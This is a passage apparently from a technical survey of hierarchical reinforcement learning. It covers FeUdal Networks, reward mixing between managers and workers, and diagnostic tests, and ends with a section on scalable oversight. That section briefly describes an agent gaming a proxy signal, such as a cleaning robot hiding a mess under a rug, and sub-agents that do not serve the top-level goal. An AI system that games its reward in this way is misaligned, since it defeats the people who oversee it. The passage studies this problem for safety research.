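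A worker whose return ends with the subtask has the same choice in both cases, so no single $\alpha$ works for both. A worker with a longer horizon could learn the difference, but it would then have to do the long-range credit assignment that the manager is supposed to handle.

### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of a mixture in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, training a neural manager and worker on Atari games. Both levels use features that a shared network extracts from the game image. The manager computes a latent state $s_t$, a learned list of numbers, from these features and outputs a goal $g_t$, a unit vector in the same space.

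The goal is a direction in which the latent state should move over the next $c = 10$ steps. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected the worker to follow directions more reliably than it could reach arbitrary points, and a direction can be useful in many states. For instance, when they held one goal fixed in the submarine game Seaquest, the worker brought the submarine up for air.

The manager learns from the task reward with this update:

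$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M\, \nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $d_{\cos}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The advantage $A_t^M$ is the task return minus the manager's estimate of it. Suppose the manager's goal pointed right but the latent state moved up. The update turns the goal upwards if the return was higher than estimated, and downwards if it was lower. The manager therefore learns about the move that took place, even if it differed from the goal, much as it does with HAC's hindsight actions.

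This update skips over the worker's individual actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that it is a proper policy gradient if the worker's ten-step moves spread around the requested direction in a particular bell-shaped pattern, the von Mises–Fisher distribution. An untrained worker doesn't move like this, but its pseudo-reward encourages it to:

$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_{\cos}\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

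Each term compares the movement since an earlier step with the goal from that step. Suppose $c$ is 2 and the manager's goal is a move to the right both times. If the latent state moves one unit up and then one unit right, the latest move matches the goal exactly and scores 1. The movement over both steps is diagonal and scores 0.71, so the pseudo-reward is their average, about 0.85. As in the Director example, a tiny move can earn the full cosine reward.

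The worker maximises $R_t + \alpha R_t^I$, where $R_t$ is the task return and $R_t^I$ the pseudo-return. The two levels have separate value estimates, so the pseudo-reward isn't included in the manager's. They can also have different discount factors, so the worker can concentrate on the near future while the manager plans further ahead.

The value of $\alpha$ can understate the influence of the pseudo-reward, which arrives at every step. In most of the Atari tests, the worker's discount factor was 0.95 and training clipped each task reward to between −1 and 1. A pseudo-reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted return of 20. With $\alpha = 1$, following the subgoals perfectly is therefore worth as much as 20 maximum task rewards received immediately, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ it is worth as much as one. A designer should compare the sizes of the two returns as well as the weights.

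### Two safeguards

A worker that receives task reward could learn to choose its actions from the game image alone. FeUdal Networks prevents this through the way it feeds goals into the worker. It adds up the most recent goals and converts the sum into a vector of 16 numbers:

$$w_t = \Phi \sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i$$

The worker's network produces a matrix $U_t$ with one row for each action, and $U_t w_t$ gives the actions' scores. The conversion $\Phi$ has no bias, so the worker can't set $\Phi$ to zero and use a constant $b$ in place of every goal. Setting $\Phi$ to zero instead gives every action a score of zero, and the worker acts at random.

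This ensures that the goals influence the worker's actions, but only the pseudo-reward encourages the worker to follow them. The safeguard also does little if the manager always issues nearly the same goal, because the goal then acts as a constant.

The other safeguard preserves the meaning of the latent state by treating $s_{t+c} - s_t$ as fixed, so the update adjusts only the goal. The manager's network computes both the goal and the states compared with it, so training could otherwise increase the cosine by changing the states, for example until every event in the game looked like a move in the same direction.

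### Results and ablations

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FeUdal Networks with a flat agent built on an LSTM, a network with memory, with roughly as many parameters. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many traps and few rewards, the flat agent took over 300 million observations to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and stayed at that score until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks solved the room in under 200 million observations, then explored several others and scored up to 2,600 points. Its goals in the first room corresponded to useful landmarks, including the ladder and the key.

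The discount factors also differed in this game, 0.99 for the flat agent and 0.999 for the manager, so the second level may not account for the whole gain. The reported curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so a typical run could be much worse.

On Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, the two-level agent was clearly ahead, and on Frostbite its score was seven times the next best. The agents did equally well on Hero and Space Invaders. The flat agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On Seaquest and Breakout, it did best with a low discount factor, which suggests that immediate rewards mattered more in those games than long-range planning.

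To test the main parts of the design, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained these variants:

- A "non-feudal" agent trained the manager's goals with gradients from the worker and had no pseudo-reward, so the goals had no set meaning.
- Another agent trained its manager with an ordinary policy gradient.
- A third used points in the latent space as goals instead of directions.
- A purely feudal agent trained its worker on pseudo-reward alone.

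The purely feudal agent did worse than the full system, which is direct evidence that some task reward helped the worker. Removing that reward did less damage than the other three changes.

The best $\alpha$ depended on the game. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 with the other settings fixed. Scores on Gravitar and Amidar clearly rose with $\alpha$, so the best value for those games could be above 1, though it could be lower for others.

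Sharing the task reward did not prevent all reuse. The agents normally repeated each chosen action four times. When Vezhnevets and colleagues transferred trained agents to a version without repeats, the two-level agent learned better than one trained from scratch in every game they tried, while the flat agent benefited from transfer only on Ms. Pacman. The games and their rewards stayed the same, however, so this doesn't test whether the worker could serve a new task. (Director, whose standard worker receives no task reward, shows that full hiding can also work with learned goals.)

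### What later ablations removed

In theory, the two levels can still converge when the worker sees some of the task reward. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence under certain conditions for problems with finitely many states and actions, and its proof allows the worker's reward to combine task reward with distance to the subgoal. The levels converge to what amounts to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can earn more of its own reward by changing its policy alone. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for the task.

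Later experiments mostly remove the pseudo-reward and keep the task reward. They can show whether rewarding the worker for following the manager's subgoals helps, but not whether the worker needs the task reward.

Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023), in *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, control simulated robots with a hierarchy that has a worker for each limb and sub-managers for larger parts of the body. They add the task reward to the pseudo-reward at every level because they found that lower levels could settle on poor behaviour with pseudo-reward alone. On a two-legged walker, using only the task reward gave a lower return than this mixture, and the robot was more likely to get stuck in a poor gait, such as jumping instead of walking. Training all levels together on the task reward also gave a lower return and needed more experience. Each version had only four runs.

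*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for teams of agents. The workers normally receive rewards based on the advantage estimated at the level above, so they learn which actions turned out better than that level's estimate. Replacing these rewards with the environment's reward made results much worse in the more complex foraging scenarios.

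*HiEdit* (2026) is a two-level method for making repeated corrections to a trained model. Its pseudo-reward compares updating a few selected layers with updating all of them. Giving both levels the same reward instead lowered average performance by 4.03%.

A larger application comes from Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System*. Their manager decides whether each order should go by drone or by ground vehicle, and the workers score the available vehicles of that type. The workers' reward is

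$$r_t^w = r_t^{ex} + \alpha\, r_t^{in}$$

The first term rewards matching, picking up and delivering orders, with weights of 1.5, 3 and 10, and includes smaller terms for efficiency and speed. The manager also receives this term. The second term is positive if an order goes to the manager's preferred vehicle type and negative otherwise.

In simulations with 50 vehicles, the system delivered 39 orders on data from Shanghai and 88 on data from Chengdu. The best competing methods delivered 31 and 71. Removing the pseudo-reward noticeably reduced performance, and removing the intermediate task rewards reduced it further. Lei and colleagues did not test workers with pseudo-reward alone, so the workers may not have needed the task reward.

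Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their task reward doesn't penalise drones' energy use or ground vehicles' detours. Sharing this reward with the workers therefore can't make them reduce either.

*ARISE* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a condition. Its agent, which selects skills to help it solve problems, earns 1 for a correct answer and another 1 if it also used a selected skill. Using a skill earns nothing if the answer is wrong, whereas a weighted sum would still give the agent $\alpha$ for obeying a useless instruction. However, the agent gets no reward for practising skills until it can solve some of the problems. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the skill helped, so the agent can earn it by using a harmless but unnecessary skill.

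### Giving the manager a share of the worker's reward

When a subgoal produces little task reward early in training, the manager can't tell whether it was a bad choice or the worker simply failed. Kreidieh and colleagues address this by changing the manager's objective. If $\eta_m$ is the expected task return and $\eta_w$ the worker's expected pseudo-return, their manager maximises

$$\eta_m' = \eta_m + \lambda\,\eta_w$$

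The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the worker's success counts in the manager's objective. Suppose the manager asks for a move of 5 metres, the worker moves 3, and the worker's penalty is the 2-metre difference. Asking for 4 metres would reduce the penalty to 1 if the worker still moved 3. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this reduction would add 0.1 to the manager's objective over ten steps. That could decide between two otherwise equal subgoals, but an apple worth 1 point would still outweigh it.

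Kreidieh and colleagues compute this saving directly instead of leaving the manager to learn about it by trial and error. Normally, the worker's network treats the subgoal as a fixed input. In their method, CHER, the manager's output feeds into the worker's network during training, so gradients can pass back to the manager. These gradients measure how a small change in the subgoal would affect the worker's immediate reward and, through its actions, its later return.

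CHER's manager still learns from the task reward, and its subgoals keep their meaning because the worker's pseudo-reward measures distance from them. In the non-feudal version of FeUdal Networks, by contrast, the goals were trained only through the worker's gradients.

Kreidieh and colleagues tested CHER with ten runs per task and chose $\lambda$ for each task separately, between 0.005 and 0.02. On Ant Gather, the task with apples and bombs, CHER scored 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same agent with $\lambda = 0$. In a highway simulation where automated cars have to reduce stop-and-go traffic, it scored 4,546, compared with 3,852 with $\lambda = 0$, and its cars learned to leave gaps that kept the traffic waves from spreading. CHER learned more slowly at first on both tasks. On Bipedal Soccer, it needed half as many steps as HIRO.

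On Ant Gather, a small $\lambda$ improved the worker's pseudo-return but barely changed the task reward. A moderate value slowed early learning but led to the best results. A large value slowed or stopped training without improving the pseudo-return much further. At that setting, the manager probably gave too much weight to what the worker could already do.

CHER also made the worker's policy change less during training, so the manager's problem was closer to stationary. But the worker still receives no task reward, so CHER can't teach it to avoid the wet floor.

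*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) also found that changing the manager's reward helped. It gave a pseudo-reward to the manager, the worker or both in agents such as HIRO and HRAC. Giving it to both worked best. When only one received it, the manager's version, which favours reachable subgoals, helped more than the worker's, especially when task rewards were rare.

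### Workers that are separate agents

The levels can also be separate agents, each with its own observations. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) gave one manager several workers that act at the same time. They describe the manager's task as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for getting someone with different incentives to act on one's behalf.

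In Ahilan and Dayan's first test, each "listener" must reach a coloured landmark, but only a "speaker", which can't move, knows which one. They made the speaker the manager. It names a landmark for each listener, and the listener's reward is minus its distance from that landmark, even if the speaker has named the wrong one. Only the speaker receives the task reward, which depends on the listeners' distances from their true targets.

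They compared this arrangement with DDPG and MADDPG, which both give every agent the task reward. DDPG agents learn independently, while in MADDPG each agent's value estimates can use all the agents' observations and actions during training. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, and values closer to zero are better. The last column is for agents that simply move to the centre of the landmarks.

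| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener, MADDPG matched the feudal system on three landmarks, learning in fewer than half as many episodes, and was slightly better on six. The feudal system did much better with 12 landmarks or with three or more listeners. With ten listeners, the other methods did worse than moving to the centre.

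The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the task reward, because Ahilan and Dayan also specified what each message meant for the worker's reward, while agents that shared the task reward had to develop their own language. The feudal system also benefited from training the workers before the manager and, in the 12-landmark task, from having the manager repeat each message for eight steps. Without repetition, it performed about as well as MADDPG. Skipping the workers' early training hurt it less than removing repetition did.

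In a second test, three listeners had to cover three targets among six landmarks without colliding. The task reward was only partly hidden from the workers, who received their own collision penalties, while the manager received only the reward for covering targets. The feudal system covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents in both competing systems collided over four times as often.

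This division is a useful alternative to weighting the whole task reward. The worker can learn about the penalties it causes without receiving rewards that might draw it away from its subgoal. On the wet floor, the worker would receive the penalty for wet cells but not the reward for the coin. However, the manager should usually receive these penalties too, or it can't learn that reaching some subgoals incurs large ones.

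### A rule for choosing

At first, the worker should receive the pseudo-reward plus penalties for any undesirable effects it causes during a subtask, such as collisions, damage and energy use. Only the manager should receive rewards for outcomes, such as reaching the task's goal. This is the best starting point if other tasks will reuse the worker or if the manager has information that the worker lacks.

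The designer can then train otherwise identical agents whose workers also receive the outcome rewards, using several values of $\alpha$ and several runs for each. One value should be 0, so that the worker learns from task reward alone. To set the range, the designer can measure how much pseudo-return a typical successful subtask earns and how much task return is available in the same time. In the coin example, both are 1, so values such as 0.3, 1 and 3 would be sensible.

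If the worker is meant to follow subgoals, a higher task reward is not enough to justify a mixture. The designer should also start the worker from the same states with different subgoals and record how often it reaches each one. If the mixture raises the task reward but the worker goes to the same place regardless of the subgoal, the worker is ignoring the manager, and a flat agent may do just as well. If reuse matters, the designer should also freeze the worker, move the task's goal and measure how quickly a new manager learns.

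If the worker often fails to reach subgoals that would have helped the task, giving the manager a share of the pseudo-reward is a better remedy. The designer can start with a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, adjust it for the scale of the rewards, and compare final rather than early results, since CHER's early results were sometimes worse. If the worker reaches more subgoals with a larger $\lambda$ but task reward falls, the manager is choosing subgoals that are too easy.

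## Finding which level is at fault

To find out why a trained two-level agent earns little task reward, a designer can log each episode and then replace one part of the agent at a time.

### Four quantities to log

For every episode, the designer should record the subgoals the manager set, the subgoals the worker reached, the pseudo-reward and the task reward. Recording both rewards for each subtask also helps. The three kinds of misalignment from the four rooms then show up as different patterns in these records.

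| Misalignment | Subgoals reached | Pseudo-reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful subgoals | Most | High | Low, with no losses during subtasks |
| Missed subgoals | Few | Low, or high if the worker earns it for progress | Low, mainly where the worker misses |
| Harmful routes | Most | High | Low, with losses during subtasks |

The designer can tell unhelpful subgoals from harmful routes by when the agent loses task reward. A robot pacing between hallways gets zero task reward at each step, while one that crosses wet cells loses points on the way. If the task reward comes only at the end, as with the parcel, this difference disappears, and the designer has to log the damage directly, for example by recording whether the robot still holds the parcel after each subtask.

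The record of reached subgoals should come from an independent check, because the agent can misjudge whether it has reached one. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot arms carry out up to ten pick-and-place subgoals per task, checks every subgoal against the simulator's state. One of the systems it tested, PSP-Agent, wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete. The benchmark also records when a robot completes a subgoal and later undoes it.

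If the agent decides when a subtask ends, the designer should also log how long each subtask lasts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways an options agent can degenerate into an effectively flat one. Its options can shrink to single actions, or one option can run for the whole task.

### An invented example of 1,000 episodes

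In a hypothetical example, a designer logs 1,000 episodes and separates those in which the worker reached its subgoals from those in which it missed them.

| | Episodes | Task solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals reached | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Subgoals missed | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The agent succeeds twice as often when the worker does not follow the manager's subgoals. The difference is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The designer has good reason to suspect that the subgoals are unhelpful or that the worker does damage while pursuing them.

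But the two groups of episodes may differ in difficulty. Suppose 180 of the episodes started in the same room as the goal, and this room has narrow doorways that the worker often misses. The same 1,000 episodes could then divide like this:

| Starting room | Solved when subgoals reached | Solved when subgoals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same room as the goal | 90 of 100 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Another room | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

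From either kind of start, the agent does better when the worker reaches its subgoals. The overall comparison showed the opposite because 80% of the subgoals the worker missed were in easy episodes, compared with 11% of those it reached.

Solving the task can also cause a missed subgoal. If the robot strays onto the goal on its way to a hallway, the episode ends at once and the subgoal is logged as missed.

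Splitting the log by difficulty corrects only for differences that the designer recorded. It is more reliable to save the starting states, rerun the agent from them with one part changed, and compare the results.

### A scripted manager over the learned worker

The designer can freeze the worker and replace the manager with a script that sets subgoals known to lead to the goal. If the agent then succeeds much more often, the manager was at fault. If it still fails, the worker is the most likely cause.

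Ahn, Choi and colleagues ran this test on HIQL, the offline two-level method, in eight of OGBench's harder maze tasks (*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In their script, the subgoal was always the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path. With its learned manager, HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the tasks. When the script replaced the manager and the worker stayed the same, it succeeded about 90% of the time.

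They then looked for the fault inside the manager. HIQL's manager learns to prefer states with a higher value than the current one, so values should rise along a good route. Far from the goal, the learned values often fell along such routes, which trained the manager to avoid good subgoals. On humanoidmaze-giant-stitch, the value rose over only 71% of the 100-step stretches on near-optimal routes.

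The proposed remedy, OTA, learns the manager's values from updates that each span several steps. With OTA, the share of rising stretches increased to 94%, and success rose from 28% to 79%. On antmaze-giant-stitch, however, success rose from 2% to 37% while the share rose only from 91% to 94%, so the share doesn't fully explain the gain.

The same method can fail for a different reason on another task. Hyeon and colleagues gave HIQL-style workers good subgoals for moving cubes, but the workers whose subgoal codes were trained with the value function still often failed.

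In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found the manager at fault in an agent that plans with a learned world model. They added an upper level to a frozen planner called LeWorldModel and tested it on PushT, a block-pushing task. With goals 50 steps away, the original flat planner succeeded 52.7% of the time and the two-level version 38.7%. When they replaced the upper level's subgoals with recorded future states, success rose to 73.3%. The lower level could therefore make good use of subgoals, but the upper level was choosing poor ones.

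*LADDER* suggests that the worker is at fault instead. In one of its systems, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) splits the instruction into subgoals and checks whether a learned robot policy has completed them. This system solved 25.0% of episodes. With correct subgoals and completion checks from the simulator, the same robot policy solved only 29.6%.

The policy solved 85.4% of tasks with a single subgoal. If subgoals succeeded independently at that rate, the agent would solve about 45% of five-subgoal tasks, but with correct subgoals and checks it solved only 11.1%. Testing the worker on one subgoal at a time can therefore overestimate how well it will do on longer tasks. Those tasks put more objects on the table, and the worker has to continue from wherever its last attempt ended.

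The manager can also be at fault for moving on at the wrong time. In *LADDER*'s systems without a completion check, between 33% and 43% of subgoals failed because the manager moved on too early and never returned to them. When the vision-language model checked for completion, the manager's decisions of all kinds caused 7.1% of subgoals to fail in one system and 13.8% in another.

A good result with a scripted manager doesn't prove that the worker can reach every useful subgoal. Ahn and colleagues' script kept each subgoal close, so their worker might still fail to reach useful subgoals farther away.

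A bad result with a scripted manager may be the script's fault. In one part of *LADDER*, the script set a subgoal aside if the worker hadn't completed it within 600 steps, a limit chosen for one policy. With a slower policy, the script solved 22.2% of episodes, while a manager based on a vision-language model solved 25.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but a scripted manager can't be assumed to give the best possible result.

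### The learned manager over a near-perfect worker

The opposite test keeps the learned manager and replaces the worker. In a simulator, the designer can write a controller that uses exact positions, or place the robot directly in the requested state. If the success rate rises sharply, the learned worker was at fault. If it stays low, the fault is in the manager or its goal space.

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tried this with simulated robot arms. Their manager is a vision-language model that issues short commands. The worker was a scripted controller with access to the simulator's state, which carried out correct commands almost perfectly. The full system solved about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Versions of the manager that lacked, for example, memory or a text description of the scene did worse, and some solved almost none.

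The manager can therefore ruin the result even when the worker is excellent. But the scripted controller recognised only certain verbs and nouns and did nothing when it couldn't interpret a command. A learned worker might have carried out some of the commands the controller ignored, so the test may exaggerate the manager's faults.

*LADDER* has a less controlled comparison of workers. In simulation, PSP-Agent solved 40.1% of episodes using the same vision-language model as the system that solved 25.0%, but it moves the arm with programmed actions instead of a learned policy. It also had exact depth measurements, which the learned policy lacked. On real robots, where it had to estimate depth, it still did better on tasks with several subgoals, solving 76.2% against 31.0% on one type of arm and 75.0% against 58.3% on another. The worker may not account for the whole gain, because the two systems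 also recover from failures differently and used different vision-language models in the real-robot tests.

GPT-Policy, the best system on the benchmark, solved 62.0% in simulation. It uses both programmed actions and a different vision-language model, so its lead over the learned-policy systems can't be credited to one level.

Testing with a near-perfect worker can also hide a harmful route, because a robot that the designer places directly in the next hallway never crosses the wet floor. It is better to test two scripted workers, one that takes the shortest route and one that avoids the water. If only the second does well, the manager's subgoals are usable, but the worker needs a pseudo-reward that discourages crossing the water.

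The two replacement tests are most informative together.

| Scripted manager, learned worker | Learned manager, near-perfect worker | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Manager |
| Fails | Succeeds | Worker |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Poor match between the levels |
| Fails | Fails | Both levels, the goal space or the time limit |

If both tests succeed, the manager may be setting distant subgoals that only a near-perfect worker can reach, while the script sets closer ones. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) calls this kind of coordination failure a coupling mismatch and associates it with training the levels separately on fixed data. It retrains both levels on the agent's own successful attempts, so the manager learns to set subgoals its worker can reach and the worker practises on its manager's plans.

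If both tests fail, the designer should combine the scripted manager with the near-perfect worker. If that fails too, training either level further is unlikely to help until the designer changes the goal space, the time limit or the scripts.

If the subgoals are unhelpful, the remedy is better value estimates or a richer goal space. If the worker misses its subgoals, the remedy is relabelling or closer subgoals. If it reaches them by harmful routes, the remedy is to add penalties to its reward.

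### The same subgoals under a different pseudo-reward

Replacing the worker doesn't show whether it lacked skill or was learning from the wrong reward. To find out, the designer can record the manager's subgoals and the states in which it set them, then train two copies of the worker for the same extra time. One keeps the old pseudo-reward, and the other also loses a point for each wet cell. Both then attempt the recorded subgoals from the recorded states.

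If both copies of the worker reach the subgoals equally often but the second, trained on the new reward, earns more task reward, the old pseudo-reward was at fault. If neither improves, the result is unclear, because the new reward may be the wrong correction or too hard to learn from. The test also can't show whether the subgoals were good, since both copies receive the same ones.

Published evidence on which level is at fault is indirect. Hu and colleagues kept the manager fixed and compared two versions of the worker, a small robot policy with and without further training on demonstrations from the simulator. The extra training lowered success from 63.4% to 54.6% on short tasks and from 41.3% to 7.5% on long ones. They suspect the policy had become worse at following slightly reworded commands. In a second set of tests with different models, training the worker further on a single instruction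 lowered success from 73.3% to 32.0%.

A change in the worker's training can therefore ruin an agent whose manager stays the same, and the damage may barely show on short tasks. But these workers learned by imitation, not from a pseudo-reward. The manager also kept choosing new commands as each episode developed, so the workers didn't receive identical subgoals.

### Searching for states with high pseudo-reward and low task value

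The designer can also look for flaws in the pseudo-reward directly. For each subgoal, the designer picks out stored states with a high pseudo-reward, then runs the scripted manager and the near-perfect worker several times from each one to estimate how much task reward the agent could still earn. The manager's own value estimates are a poor substitute because they may be part of the problem.

For the delivery robot, this search would find the state in which the robot is at the door without its parcel. Such a state is evidence that the pseudo-reward or the goal space is at fault, but it explains the agent's low return only if the worker often ends up there, which the designer can check in the log. The designer could generate new states instead of using stored ones, but the search might then find states the robot can never reach.

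The closest published case concerns the manager's objective, not the worker's. In Caselli and colleagues' system, the upper level searches for a sequence of two large moves whose predicted end state is as close as possible to the goal. They compared the predicted states with those in a recording. For the moves made in the recording, the prediction error was 0.081 after the first move and 0.216 after the second. For the moves chosen by the search, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The search found plans with an almost perfect predicted end state but a poor first subgoal, which is the one the lower level has to pursue.

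Keeping the search close to moves from the training data raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. The lower level was the same throughout, which is further evidence that the upper level was at fault. Following the whole plan without revising it raised success to 64.0% at 50 steps but lowered it to 22.0% at 75 steps.

### Papers that report only final results

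Caselli and colleagues point out that success rates on a benchmark don't directly show which part of a hierarchy fails. Many comparisons of two-level agents still report little else. Even in Ahn and colleagues' paper, the main benchmark results are success rates, and the argument that HIQL's manager is at fault depends on the separate test with scripted subgoals.

Removing components one at a time doesn't necessarily show which level is at fault. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) compares a two-level agent with and without several of its parts. Without its memory of failed subgoals, the agent fails on complex tasks. According to the paper, this is because the memory teaches the manager to avoid unreliable subgoals. That explanation is plausible, but a drop in performance alone can't confirm it, because changing the manager's choices also changes what the worker practises. Reporting how often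 the worker reaches its subgoals, with and without the memory, would test the explanation more directly.

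## Human feedback and language-model sub-agents

Every method described so far assumes that the agent can easily measure its task reward. For some tasks, only a person can judge the result, and judging takes time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers might want to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting it for every training example. The robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these also reward it for hiding a mess under the rug.

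Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight and propose hierarchical reinforcement learning as one remedy. The manager makes few decisions over long periods, so it may be able to learn from occasional human judgements. The workers learn from frequent pseudo-rewards from the manager, so nobody has to watch each of their steps.

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues warn that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as a person may worry that the top-level agent doesn't serve that person's goals. They call this "an intriguing analogy" and suggest that research on hierarchies and research on safety might have useful parallels, but they do not test the idea.

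### How far the parallel with a designer goes

A designer writes a reward for an agent because they can't specify every action, and a manager gives a worker a pseudo-reward for the same reason. Either learner can earn its reward in a way nobody wanted. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The worker that takes the wet route to a hallway fails in the same way, because its pseudo-reward also leaves out something that matters.

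The parallel is weaker for the goals a network learns in training. The designer of a two-level agent can read the formula for the worker's reward, calculate what pacing or falling over would earn, and search for states where the pseudo-reward is high and the task value is low. Nobody can check a network's learned goals this way, because they are not written down. For example, if every hallway in the training building is brightly lit, a worker rewarded for reaching hallways might learn to head for the light, and the designer could not discover this from the reward formula.

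This limit applies to workers too. A worker's pseudo-reward shows what training encouraged, which may differ from what the network learned. Experiments on managers and workers are therefore better evidence about badly written rewards than about goals a network acquires by accident.

Problems are also easier to detect between a manager and a worker than between a person and an agent. The manager's real goal is the task reward, which the designer can log in every episode and compare with the pseudo-reward. There is no such number for what a person really wants, which is why oversight is difficult.

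### Rating the worker's steps

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) turned the 2016 proposal into a mathematical problem. In their model, the manager makes $H_h$ decisions and the worker takes $H_l$ steps after each one. A person can reliably judge only a sequence no longer than the larger of these two numbers, so they can't reliably judge a whole episode of $H_h H_l$ steps.

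Their example is an agent that writes an argumentative essay. The manager chooses the arguments, and the worker writes each one out. If the essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, a person can judge one passage or an outline of the ten points, but not all 2,000 words.

Yan and Lipton make two main assumptions about subgoals. The first is that the designer supplies a goal function $g(s,a)$, which gives the exact state the worker should reach when the manager makes choice $a$ in state $s$. The second is that, for every such subgoal, some worker policy reaches it with certainty in the time allowed. The second assumption is strict, and it fails in the four rooms, where a robot that slips on a third of its moves can never be certain of reaching a hallway in a fixed number of steps.

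People can give two kinds of feedback, ratings or comparisons. With ratings, a person scores only the worker's steps, each between 0 and 1. The worker's reward at step $h$ of the subtask is

$$r_l(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\left[h = H_l \text{ and } s' = g(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the person's rating, and the second term is a bonus of $\kappa$ for ending in the requested state. The manager's reward is the sum of the ratings the worker received, so nobody has to rate the manager separately.

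The bonus is at least $2H_hH_l$, twice the highest possible total rating for a whole episode. In the essay example that is 4,000, while the ratings for one passage add up to at most 200. A worker that lowered its chance of reaching the subgoal by five percentage points would lose 200 in expected bonus, the most it could gain from better ratings. It therefore learns to prioritize reaching the subgoal and to earn good ratings on the way.

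This is a mixture of task reward and pseudo-reward in which the pseudo-reward dominates. A worker trained on it would avoid the wet floor if a dry route also reached the hallway in time, because people would rate the wet steps lower. It would skip the coin to reach the doorway. If the coin were worth more, the manager would have to set collecting it as a subgoal, which it could do only if the goal function included that subgoal.

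The large bonus also makes the manager's problem more stable. Yan and Lipton's algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, estimates the value of each choice as

$$Q(s,a) = \min\left(H_hH_l,\; U(s,a) + V(g(s,a))\right)$$

where $U(s,a)$ is an optimistic estimate of the ratings that a fully trained worker would earn on the subtask, and $V$ is the value of the state that follows. The optimism leads the manager to try subtasks it knows little about. Missed subgoals lower $U$, but the formula always assumes that the worker ends in the requested state. As with hindsight actions in HAC, the manager can then plan as if its worker were perfect, and the outcomes it expects don't shift while the worker learns.

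The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best manager and workers for the given goal function. With a standard learning method for the workers, regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 times as many episodes reduce the bound on this average to a tenth. The bound is a sum over subtasks, so the workers' shortfalls add rather than multiply. Ratings of short pieces of work are enough to train both the manager and the workers.

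The sum runs over all distinct subtasks, though. If a building has many identical rooms, the agent can count them as one and learn quickly. But nearly every partly written essay is a different state, so the bound could be far too large to be useful in Yan and Lipton's own example. The model also limits only the length of the passage a person rates, but the state is the whole essay so far, and the person may need to know what came before the passage to rate it.

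Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the learned agent is only as good as its goal function. If the designer has several candidate goal functions, the agent can learn to choose between them and do nearly as well as it would with the best one. But it still can't discover a useful subgoal that none of the candidates includes.

### Comparing two attempts

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score each one. Yan and Lipton show that such comparisons may be insufficient if they cover only the worker's behaviour, however many there are. For example, a person can say which of two passages makes an economic argument better, and which of two others makes a legal argument better, but these answers don't reveal whether an essay should use the economic argument or the legal one.

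The manager may therefore need comparisons of its own, between two outlines for example. But an outline's value depends on how well the worker will carry it out, so the person has to imagine a worker. Yan and Lipton consider two possibilities. With current feedback, the person judges each plan by what today's worker would make of it. With idealised feedback, they assume that the worker will carry out every subgoal perfectly. (The people in MENTOR, who often ignored what the worker could reach, gave something close to idealised feedback.)

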